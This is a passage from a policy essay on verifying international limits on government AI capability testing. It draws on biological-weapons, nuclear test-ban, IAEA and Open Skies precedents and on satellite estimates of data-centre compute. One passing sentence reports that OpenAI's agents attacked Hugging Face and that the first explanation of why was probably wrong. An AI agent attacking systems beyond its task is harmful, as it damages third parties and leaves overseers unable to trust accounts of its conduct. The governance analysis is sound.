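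Members did not return to formal talks on verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025 members could not agree on the rules of procedure or programme of work for their annual meeting, as the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records. The meeting was due to last three days but ended on the first.

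The working group made more progress in August 2026. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text of its final report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of the text is binding until members accept the whole document. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process risked "imploding". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

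Even a successful session would not bring inspections. The draft proposes a further working group to discuss verification, and in August delegates still disagreed about what that group could consider and whether any result could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and that Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft at recent sessions. The BWC Working Group decides by consensus, so any one of these states can block the draft.

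Yassif and colleagues, who favour much greater openness, acknowledge that even intrusive inspections might not settle whether a laboratory is developing weapons, because the same research serves both defence and weapons development. They suggest voluntary visits and other checks that would make states more confident, though without guaranteeing a definite answer.

### Applying Article I to AI testing

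AI evaluators also build the threat to study it, but they can do less to make it harmless. Battelle could fill a bomblet with a safe substitute and still learn how the bomblet spread its contents. A cyber evaluation can use a simulated victim, as the British institute did with Zero Energy, but the attacker has to be the real model with its safeguards off. Testers would learn little about the model that worried them by testing a weaker one.

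The distinction between reproducing a threat and inventing one carries over better to AI. Testing a model that a company is about to sell resembles Project Jefferson, because the danger will exist whether or not the state studies it. Training a model specially to write better exploits, just to see how good it could become, is closer to the cowpox experiment. States could agree to do the first kind of work openly and renounce the second. But they would have trouble applying the rule, because evaluators sometimes train an existing model further to find out what it can do. Companies such as Xiaomi also include security tasks in their ordinary training, so a commercial product might break a rule meant for weapons laboratories.

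AI testing has no obvious equivalent of the bomblet. The ban on delivery devices is useful because, as the draft code explains, germs have peaceful uses but most devices for spreading them in an attack do not. An inspector who found a Soviet-style bomblet would not need to establish its owner's intent. An inspector who found the harness that lets a model run commands would still need to, because the same software can let the model repair a network.

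An exploit comes closer to the bomblet, because someone wrote it to break into a computer. But defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious and check that a repair works, so a total ban on exploits would stop much of the testing it was supposed to make safe. Negotiators could try a narrower ban on attack software configured for a particular foreign power grid. Such software would be a fair digital counterpart to the bomblet, and the ban would still allow tests on invented networks.

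A ban on software would give much less warning of an attack than a ban on germ weapons. A state that wants to use germs as weapons has to build and store devices, which inspectors could find if a treaty let them in. But a state with a capable AI model could wait until the day it wanted to attack to write the banned software.

Declarations would be easier to adapt, provided they covered every agency, as in the draft code. If Britain declared the tests at its AI institute but not at GCHQ, or the United States declared its civilian tests but not the National Security Agency's, the declarations would omit the organisations a rival feared most. Intelligence agencies would probably resist, as American ones did in 2001. A state could still declare that such an agency was testing models, and on what kinds of target, without disclosing the results.

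## Nuclear test limits and measurement without disclosure

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear explosions. In the 1960s and 1970s, both countries experimented with *peaceful nuclear explosions*, which used nuclear devices for excavation and other engineering work. These devices were essentially bombs, so either side could have developed weapons while claiming to do engineering.

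### One limit for bombs and canals

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limits underground weapon tests to the force of 150 kilotons of TNT, or about ten Hiroshima bombs. On its own, the treaty would have left a loophole, because a state could set off a larger explosion and claim it was for a peaceful purpose, such as digging a canal. The two governments closed the loophole with the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), which sets the same limit for any single peaceful explosion.

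The two treaties classify explosions by location. The State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that any explosion at a specified weapon test site counts as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere has to be peaceful. Article III of the 1976 treaty adds a purpose criterion by banning any explosion that "does not carry out a peaceful application". This criterion matters little, because a state that lied about its purpose would gain almost nothing. It could have legally set off the same explosion at its test site.

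Large engineering projects might need several explosions within seconds of each other. The treaty allows such groups up to a total of 1,500 kilotons. Distant instruments can't reliably separate the explosions, and one of them might be an oversized weapon test, so the negotiators let the other side observe more as the total yield rose.

| Planned total yield | What the other side could do under the 1976 arrangements |
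|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Use its own distant instruments and data from the host |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers, if both sides agreed they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons (groups only) | Send observers and measure each explosion on site |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons (groups only) | Also place seismometers around the site to look for an undeclared extra explosion |

The Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its territory. A later protocol allowed inspections of tests above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of those above 50. Both treaties came into force in December 1990.

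The shared limit meant that engineers had to do without larger peaceful explosions. According to the telegram, the negotiators put considerable effort into finding a way to allow them without helping weapons designers, and found none. Weapons designers gave up less. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Washington raised this to 150 overnight because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. The limit took effect only in 1976, and until then both sides were free to test their next generation of large warheads.

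States could treat AI testing the same way. If they can't tell defensive work from offensive work, they can apply one rule to both. For example, they might forbid training a model specifically to make it better at attacking computers, whatever the reason. A rival would then only have to find out whether the training had happened.

This rule would hinder defenders, because evaluators could no longer train a model further to learn what a criminal could get out of it. They would find out only after a criminal had done it. The nuclear limit did not have this drawback, because criminals were not going to set off 200-kiloton underground explosions. The rule would make most sense for work that adds much to a state's offensive power and little to its defences, such as rehearsing attacks on an exact copy of a foreign power grid. Governments would probably also do as Schlesinger did and set any limit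 just above what they already planned to build.

### India's peaceful bomb

India's first nuclear explosion shows the risk of an agreement that relies on the word "peaceful" alone. Canada had supplied the CIRUS research reactor, and in 1956 the United States agreed to provide heavy water for it. India promised to use the water only for research into, and the use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". No inspectors checked the reactor.

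By 1970 American officials suspected that India might use plutonium from CIRUS in an explosive and call the explosion peaceful. They told India's Atomic Energy Commission in a note that the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons", and that using American help to develop them would break the agreements. Indian representatives disagreed, and thought that an explosion to build a canal or reservoir would comply with the agreements. The State Department official Sisco later attached the American note to a briefing, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972).

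On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device of about 8 kilotons under the Thar Desert and called it peaceful. In a cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) reviewed what Indian officials had said beforehand and found "no dissimulation", as they had spoken only of studying peaceful uses. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018) quotes Raja Ramanna, the device's principal designer, as later admitting that the test "was a bomb".

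A 150-kiloton limit would not have stopped India from showing that it could make a bomb, because 8 kilotons was enough. Such a limit suits two states that already have large arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. India refused to sign, partly because the treaty made no exception for peaceful explosions.

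A government that promised to test AI models only "for defensive purposes" would be making the same kind of promise India made, and might sincerely believe that breaking into a rival's network to learn its methods was defensive. Negotiators would do better to list the acts they want to ban, and to do so before anyone has a reason to dispute what the promise means.

### Three inspections or seven

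A ban on all nuclear tests would avoid arguments about purpose, but someone would have to check that nobody was testing in secret. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva outlined a monitoring system that included seismometers, which record earthquakes. Underground explosions proved harder to monitor than the experts had expected. Corden describes *decoupling*, a method of cheating that came to notice in 1959, in which a state explodes a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but Soviet leaders feared that they would spy.

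The two governments therefore bargained over the number of visits. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three a year in 1960, when the Americans wanted 20, and withdrew the offer in 1961. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted that two to four would be acceptable. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only range Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The Americans then lowered their demand to seven, but the Soviets stayed at three.

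Neither figure, three visits a year or seven, came from seismology. If one of 60 unexplained tremors in a year were a secret test (both numbers are invented), inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 5% of the time with three visits and about 12% with seven. Real inspectors would choose better, but they still couldn't be sure of catching a single test. The visits were mainly a deterrent, and nobody could calculate how high a risk of being caught would deter Khrushchev.

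Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested a way round the deadlock in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. Almost three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions with few military secrets. Khrushchev could keep his three visits a year for the whole country and allow two more limited to the Kuriles. If the quotas were spread over five years, with yearly ceilings, they would permit up to seven visits in a single year. The governments never agreed on a number. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

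Wiesner's idea could be useful for AI because it separates the places a verifier most needs to inspect from those where the prover has most to hide. A state might admit inspectors often to a civilian testing institute and seldom to an intelligence agency. But AI testing has no equivalent of the Kuriles, because the intelligence agency is both the most secret place and the one a rival most wants to inspect. Inspectors would also have no signal like an earth tremor to help them decide when to visit.

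### Measuring an explosion from abroad

Under the 1974 treaty, a verifier had to estimate an explosion's size as well as notice it. Seismologists measured *P waves*, the first to arrive at a distant station, and worked out a magnitude M from their height. They then found the yield q, in kilotons, from

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where A and B came from past explosions of known size. The correction allows for local rock. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, so the same explosion looks larger in places where the rock is cooler, such as the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. In 1965 the United States exploded 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300.

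Even with a suitable correction, the American method had what specialists called a factor-of-two uncertainty. If the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Combining independent methods reduces the random part of this error. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

so with K = 2, two methods give about 1.6 and three give 1.5.

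In 1977 an American scientific panel accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yields. This led to more false alarms, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Using the best estimate of the bias, van der Vink and Paine found that a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but by no more than random error would explain. Paine worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and both men plainly favoured a complete test ban. However, a series of technical reviews had also found no basis for the accusations.

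Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a cheating state can't count on the error favouring it. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. By the same arithmetic, a 200-kiloton test would measure 150 or below about one time in five. If the errors were independent, five such tests would all do so only about once in 2,500 times. The bias correction mattered so much because an error in it would affect all five measurements alike.

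AI evaluation has a bias problem too, because a model's score depends partly on how well testers elicit its abilities. A verifier that used its usual conversion from score to danger could be as wrong as the Nevada formula was in Alaska.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant measurement with an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. American officials said the estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

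In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada, where CORRTEX measured the American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument Washington had dismissed as unreliable, had measured it at 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, and they may well have been right, since 140 is inside CORRTEX's margin of error. However, they had been slow to make the same allowance for error when judging Soviet tests.

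CORRTEX also worked only if the host announced the explosion and let foreigners drill beside it, so it could not detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX postponed a complete ban. Governments that want to keep testing AI may likewise choose a verification method that suits that aim.

Still, the experiment let each side try its instruments on an explosion that the other was also measuring. American and Chinese evaluators could similarly test an open-weight model that both already have, each using their own methods, and compare scores. If one team got 20% and the other 60%, both would learn how far to trust their estimates of each other's models. Neither would have exposed a secret model, though each would have revealed something about how well it can elicit a model's capabilities.

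### How much doubt is acceptable

The Nixon and Ford administrations knew about the factor-of-two uncertainty and accepted it. They reasoned that the United States would detect a sustained programme of larger tests, and that a single undetected one would bring little military benefit. The Reagan administration had seismic methods at least as good but called them inadequate. The administrations differed in how much doubt they would accept and, to some extent, in whether they wanted to limit testing at all.

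*The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher 2003) follows this argument from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher, who had worked on the test ban at the State Department, finds that the assumptions about verification behind American policy shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreements. The end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is appropriate, or what type. Daley uses this history to argue that instruments limit the range of reasonable answers, but politicians choose among them. Decoupling, for example, was a real technique. Opponents of a ban assumed that it would be easy and supporters that it would be hard, and the evidence was consistent with both assumptions.

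Hafemeister, who took part in the ratification of several arms treaties, is more hopeful about technical issues. In his experience, presenting them early makes them much less political by the final vote. Daley similarly recommends joint testing before positions harden, and cites a group of scientists who worked for two decades on methods that the test ban later adopted. AI negotiators probably could not wait that long, but agreeing on error rates early would at least make it harder to invent new objections at the end.

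For AI testing, the governments would have to decide how many missed secret tests and how many false accusations they could accept. Engineers can estimate both kinds of error but can't say which is worse. A verifier that finds nine out of ten secret tests might be good enough if one hidden test brings little advantage, but useless if that test produces a set of exploits ready for war.

### Explosions too small to detect

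The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, but it is still not in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) notes that the treaty can come into force only after 44 named states ratify it, and that the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

The treaty gives no minimum size for an explosion. The United States reads it as a *zero-yield* rule, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a *subcritical experiment*, which stops short of such a reaction, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress a little plutonium and study how it behaves, partly to check that old warheads still work. This reading allows such experiments but forbids one that releases nuclear energy equal to a kilogram of TNT. Other states can't tell the two apart using seismometers outside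 the country, and both can take place in the same tunnels.

The argument intensified in November 2025, when the CIA director and the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee supported President Trump's claim that Russia and China had been conducting nuclear tests. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) records a debate the next month on the dispute and the old question of ratification. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide such work. China denied it. The test-ban organisation's network had recorded two very small tremors, but they were too weak to show their cause. Nearly seventy years after the Geneva conference, monitoring can still leave accusations about very small explosions unresolved.

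Testers could also limit a cyber test by letting a model trigger a software flaw but not write a working exploit. Xiaomi's models scored far higher at triggering flaws than at writing exploits, so the two skills are different. But testers who always stopped at the first would not discover when a model began to master the second, and outsiders could not tell whether they had stopped. A complete ban on some kind of AI test would be clear, but almost impossible to enforce by remote monitoring when the tests are small.

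### A green light or a red one

Inspectors sometimes need to check an object they are not allowed to see. If a state promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors want to know that the sealed container holds a real one, but measuring its radiation to find out could also reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is equipment that makes the measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

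The two sides first agree on what to measure, such as whether a container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. They examine the equipment together and test it on harmless samples, including some that should fail. The host then places the container beside a detector in a shielded enclosure. A simple computer compares the readings with the agreed limits, switches on a green or red light, and erases the data.

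The host fears that the machine contains a hidden device that records the readings, and the inspector fears that it shows green whatever it measures. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector randomly pick one to use and another to take apart. The host will not usually release the copy that has measured a warhead, because it might still contain secrets.

In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated a barrier of this kind to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. The equipment measured a secret plutonium component from an American weapon and checked six properties, including the plutonium's mass, age and isotopic make-up, while the visitors saw only the lights. The demonstration showed that a rival could watch a measurement of a real component without learning its design, but not that the rival would believe the result, because the Americans had built the machine and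 chosen the component. No treaty has yet used such a system to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

For AI, a sealed computer could run an agreed test and reveal only whether the model scored below a limit. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove similar statements mathematically. But repeated use would leak information. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the verifier can change the limit each time, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the exact score. Daley recommends testing for this kind of leak in advance, and the parties could also fix the limit and cap the number of questions.

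But a score, high or low, would not show whether testing was defensive or offensive. A more useful information barrier might read a laboratory's test records and check whether every target was on an agreed list of invented networks and the state's own systems. The verifier would learn only whether the records passed, so the exploits would stay secret. This comes closer to checking purpose than a score does. However, the state supplies the records and could leave some out, whereas a warhead has to be physically present to pass.

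### Eight kilograms and one month

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories. Under its standard agreement, inspectors' task is to detect diversion to weapons, to other nuclear explosive devices "or for purposes unknown". Because of those last words, if plutonium is missing and the state can't explain where it went, inspectors don't have to prove that anyone was building a bomb. The mention of other explosive devices also rules out India's argument that its nuclear explosion was peaceful.

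The agency defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it could go into a weapon.

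Inspectors compare the material on hand with the records, much as chemical inspectors do, but their measurements are never exact. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Schneider's cable quotes the opinion of Canadian regulators in 1972 that India could divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Inspectors can reduce the problem with cameras, seals and more frequent checks. They also have to look for undeclared material, because a state can run a secret weapons programme alongside inspected sites, as Iraq did before 1991.

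Eight kilograms of fissile material matters most to a state that has no bomb. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* argues that if China had 200 to 300 weapons, secretly acquiring material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance, but that material for even one or two would be significant for a state with none. For AI, the corresponding amount is a single copy of a capable model's weights, and no inventory would reveal that someone had made the copy.

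The agency's time limits are even harder to adapt. They work because turning plutonium into a bomb takes time, so a monthly check may give some warning. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network within hours, so a monthly inspector would learn about an attack long after it had happened. Monitoring would have to be almost continuous to give any warning.

The rule about unknown purposes would be easier to borrow. States could agree that a laboratory must account for every run of a model with its safeguards off, and that an unexplained run is a breach whatever its purpose. Verifiers would not have to judge intent, but the rule would catch many honest laboratories, because they can be wrong about why their own models acted as they did. For example, OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face was probably wrong.

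## Observation from the air and from space

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it, in the hope that they will worry less about what their neighbours are doing. Unlike the chemical and nuclear agreements, it does not limit any weapon. Researchers now also study AI data centres from above, but they use commercial satellites and don't ask permission.

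### How a flight works

According to the Government of Canada, the Treaty on Open Skies (2002) gives each member a yearly quota of flights it must accept, and a member can't make more flights than it accepts. The original quotas, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, included 12 flights each for Ukraine and Turkey and 2 for Portugal. No country can use more than half of another's quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which has a quota of 4, so no single state can fly over it more than twice a year.

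The visitors give at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival. They don't have to reveal their route until they have landed, and must then wait at least 24 hours before flying it. The host has four hours to propose changes, for reasons such as bad weather or an unusable airfield, but no change may put any point in the country out of view. The visitors must finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving. A host could move some lorries under cover in that time, but could not hide a factory.

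Officials from the host country also fly, including at least two monitors and an interpreter. Larger aircraft carry one more monitor for each sensor station. The host can insist on supplying the aircraft. The crew can't circle over one spot or carry equipment for intercepting electronic signals. Covers that open only from outside the aircraft block the sensors on the way in and out.

The treaty also limits the sensors' *ground resolution*, the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate. It can be no finer than 30 cm for ordinary cameras, 50 cm for infrared scanners, which detect heat, and 3 metres for radar. According to The Fulcrum, the limit was intentional, because the aim was to build trust rather than to spy. Members can inspect one another's sensors before approving them, and the host provides a ground target for testing them.

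The two sides seal the film together after the flight. If the visitors' aircraft produced two original negatives, the host chooses which one to keep, so the visitors gain nothing by doctoring one of them. Any other member can request a copy of the images.

### What satellites did not offer

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had made more than 1,500 flights by 2019, even though the United States and Russia had spy satellites and anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 cm. The flights were useful mainly because all members could see the results. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of a secret satellite image has to reveal how good its satellites are or ask other countries to take its word. The rival can also call the image a fake, which would be harder to do with film that its own officers had helped to seal.

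The treaty also gave a role to states without satellites. When Russia announced its departure, The Moscow Times (2021) quoted two researchers at a Hamburg peace institute, who warned that most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites. Under the treaty, those countries could choose where to look and borrow another member's aircraft if they lacked a suitable one. The researchers also thought it unusual that people from both sides could fly in the same plane.

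### Two withdrawals

A border dispute between Russia and Georgia stopped flights under the Open Skies Treaty for the whole of 2018. The treaty requires aircraft to stay at least 10 km from the border of any state outside it. Russia applied this rule to its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. Georgia regards both regions as its own territory. BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, reported that Georgia refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over it. The members decide by consensus, so Georgia's refusal blocked the quotas for all of them.

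The United States complained that Russia was preventing flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania (The Moscow Times, 2020). In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty in November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to compliance (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*), but the United States left as planned.

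Russia then worried that America's allies could still photograph it and pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. In November 2020 it proposed an explicit ban on giving data to non-members. The other members agreed to discuss this in January, but the Carnegie Endowment (2021) recounts that just before Christmas Russia demanded legally binding acceptance by 1 January. The treaty already allowed the images to be used only for its own purposes, but Russia had no way to check where copies went. Its concern was reasonable, though the deadline left little time to resolve it.

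President Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from the treaty in June 2021 (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and the withdrawal took effect on 18 December. The treaty still has 32 members, and the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* describes monthly meetings in Vienna. But 28 of those members belong to NATO, and no member can use the treaty to fly over Russia or the United States. An agreement about AI would face the same risk, since it would be of little use without the United States and China.

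### From cooling towers to chips

Aircraft and satellites can photograph the equipment that removes heat from a data centre's chips, though not the chips themselves, which are under a roof. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI used the cooling equipment visible at a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate the site's computing capacity. The data centre was built by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

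The first step is to identify which buildings are AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three signs that distinguish one from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a *substation*, which connects the site to the power grid. In China the substation is often indoors, but its cables are still visible. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Horinger. The researchers excluded the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as ordinary ones. This left four apparently finished buildings.

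They then estimated how much heat each cooling unit could remove, based on its type and size, and calculated the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For the four buildings, the answer was 286 megawatts (MW).

Images can also indicate how much of the buildings' capacity is in use. In some, the fans on the cooling towers have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Another seems to show water vapour above a tower. From these signs, Epoch AI concluded in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that three of the buildings were running, and expected the fourth to start by December. It also allowed for empty space, because only about 76% of the server racks in the area are reportedly occupied, and lowered its estimate of power in use to 170 MW.

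To estimate the number of chips from the power, the researchers had to work out which chips Huawei had installed. They used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the power for the rest of the server and the network.

Finally, they compared these chips with the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work, so

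105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800

and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

### How wrong the estimate could be

Epoch's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the true figure could be about half the estimate or nearly double it. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had a similar margin of error.

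The power figure accounts for only part of this. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and some are much closer. For a Google building in Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. It is harder to tell from above which chips a site uses. That estimate relies on sales figures, which are less helpful where owners buy chips on the black market. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about eight times the total at Horinger.

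Analysts can also misread what they see. Epoch once mistook another kind of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An intelligence agency that made the same mistake about a rival might not publish its working, in which case nobody outside the agency could correct it.

Power connections can provide a second estimate of a data center's power capacity. In Memphis, the local utility had published an expected capacity of 150 MW for one substation at the original Colossus site. An analyst could see another substation of about the same size and infer that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility later announced a matching figure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch's estimates from cooling equipment at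 the same site had ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. But the substation method worked so well because a public body had already published the first substation's capacity, which a secretive state would not do.

### Why the roof does not reveal the purpose

An image may show that a data centre's cooling fan is turning, but not what kind of work produced the heat, because a cooling tower removes heat in the same way whatever the chips are calculating. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centres to experiment on models, train them and deploy them. Estimates based on cooling equipment also mainly measure capacity.

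Suppose a team at Horinger used 100 chips (an invented number) to test whether a model could break into a power company. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 150 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the site's present power. If the team then used the same chips to attack a real company, the heat they gave off might not change. The team could also work in the northern zone, which the researchers excluded because it had too little cooling for large numbers of AI chips.

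Images may not show whether the work is military or civilian. Cars outside show only that people are probably at work. AI companies often rent chips in other companies' data centres under secret contracts, so Epoch sometimes doesn't know who is using a site even when it has a good estimate of its size.

Better sensors would help a little. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes heat images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Open Skies Treaty allows infrared scanners with about seven times finer resolution, so flights under a similar agreement might show which parts of a building were running hot. They wouldn't show whether the heat came from training, testing or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that any method that doesn't need the rival's cooperation can reveal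 the broad outline of the rival's investment in chips and power, but is of limited use for learning what it computes.

Small data centres may also escape detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips as well as the buildings.

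Smaller data centres can occupy part of an ordinary commercial building, where analysts have few distinctive features to look for. Epoch acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Some of the gap is due to its focus on the United States and on newer, larger sites, so a government with its own satellites could probably find more. But most capability testing needs far less equipment than even a 6 MW site holds.

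### What a verifier could still use

Images can help check what a state has declared. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month, and the metal framework seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a verifier could have asked about the discrepancy.

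A limit on something visible is easier to enforce. Permits were available for 15 temporary gas turbines at the Memphis site, but aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. The authorities later approved 15 permanent turbines, and an image from that October showed 12. Checking these numbers only required counting the turbines, not knowing their purpose. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number of cooling units or the size of a substation at a declared site, although this would restrict the site's total computing power, not how it was used.

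Large undeclared sites would be hard to hide for long. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. A rival watching the area would have had about 20 months' warning. Analysts may still need a hint about where to look. Epoch found Amazon's data centres in Mississippi after reading which county they were in, then recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Warning of construction would be useful if a state were secretly preparing to train a very large model, but not if it already had one to test.

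States could also cooperate to make the estimates more accurate. Under the Open Skies Treaty, host states provide a target of known size for testing the cameras. An AI agreement could require each state to open one data centre for inspectors to count the chips and measure the power. Analysts could then use these measurements to correct their estimates for similar buildings. This would help most with the states that publish least, provided the building they chose was typical.

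The Federation of American Scientists suggests using satellite images alongside other methods, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that does this for nuclear inspections. At Horinger, inspectors could use images to decide to visit the four buildings with heavy cooling first, and to estimate roughly how many chips to expect. If they found only half as many, they would have a reason to ask where the rest were, or whether the estimate was wrong. They would need information from inside the buildings to find out what the chips had been used for.

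## Checking how computing power is used

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, but they could not tell from the chips what they had been used for. Uranium is easier to check because bomb material contains a much higher share of uranium-235 than power-station fuel, and inspectors can measure the difference. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical traces. A verifier therefore has to measure the chips while they work, or obtain records and find a way to check them.

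### Why training is opaque

Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the chips do the same kinds of calculation whether the training text comes from medical journals or transcripts of successful break-ins. The finished model reveals little more, because nobody can determine its purpose by inspecting its weights.

Seeing the training data would help an inspector, but the same general skills are useful for both attack and defence. A model that has learned to write good software has also learned much of what it needs to find flaws in other people's software. Xiaomi trained its models on coding, office work and security together, so an inspector who saw all the data would still have had to decide what the security tasks were for. After training, people could use a copy of the weights elsewhere, and records from the training site would not show this.

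Revealing the data and code would also give away secrets that would help a rival build a similar model. Daley notes that even a monitor who only wanted to confirm the size of a training run might learn which sites do national-security work. The same cluster of chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency, so the monitor could not easily inspect the customers' work without also seeing the agency's.

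### Accounting for the chips

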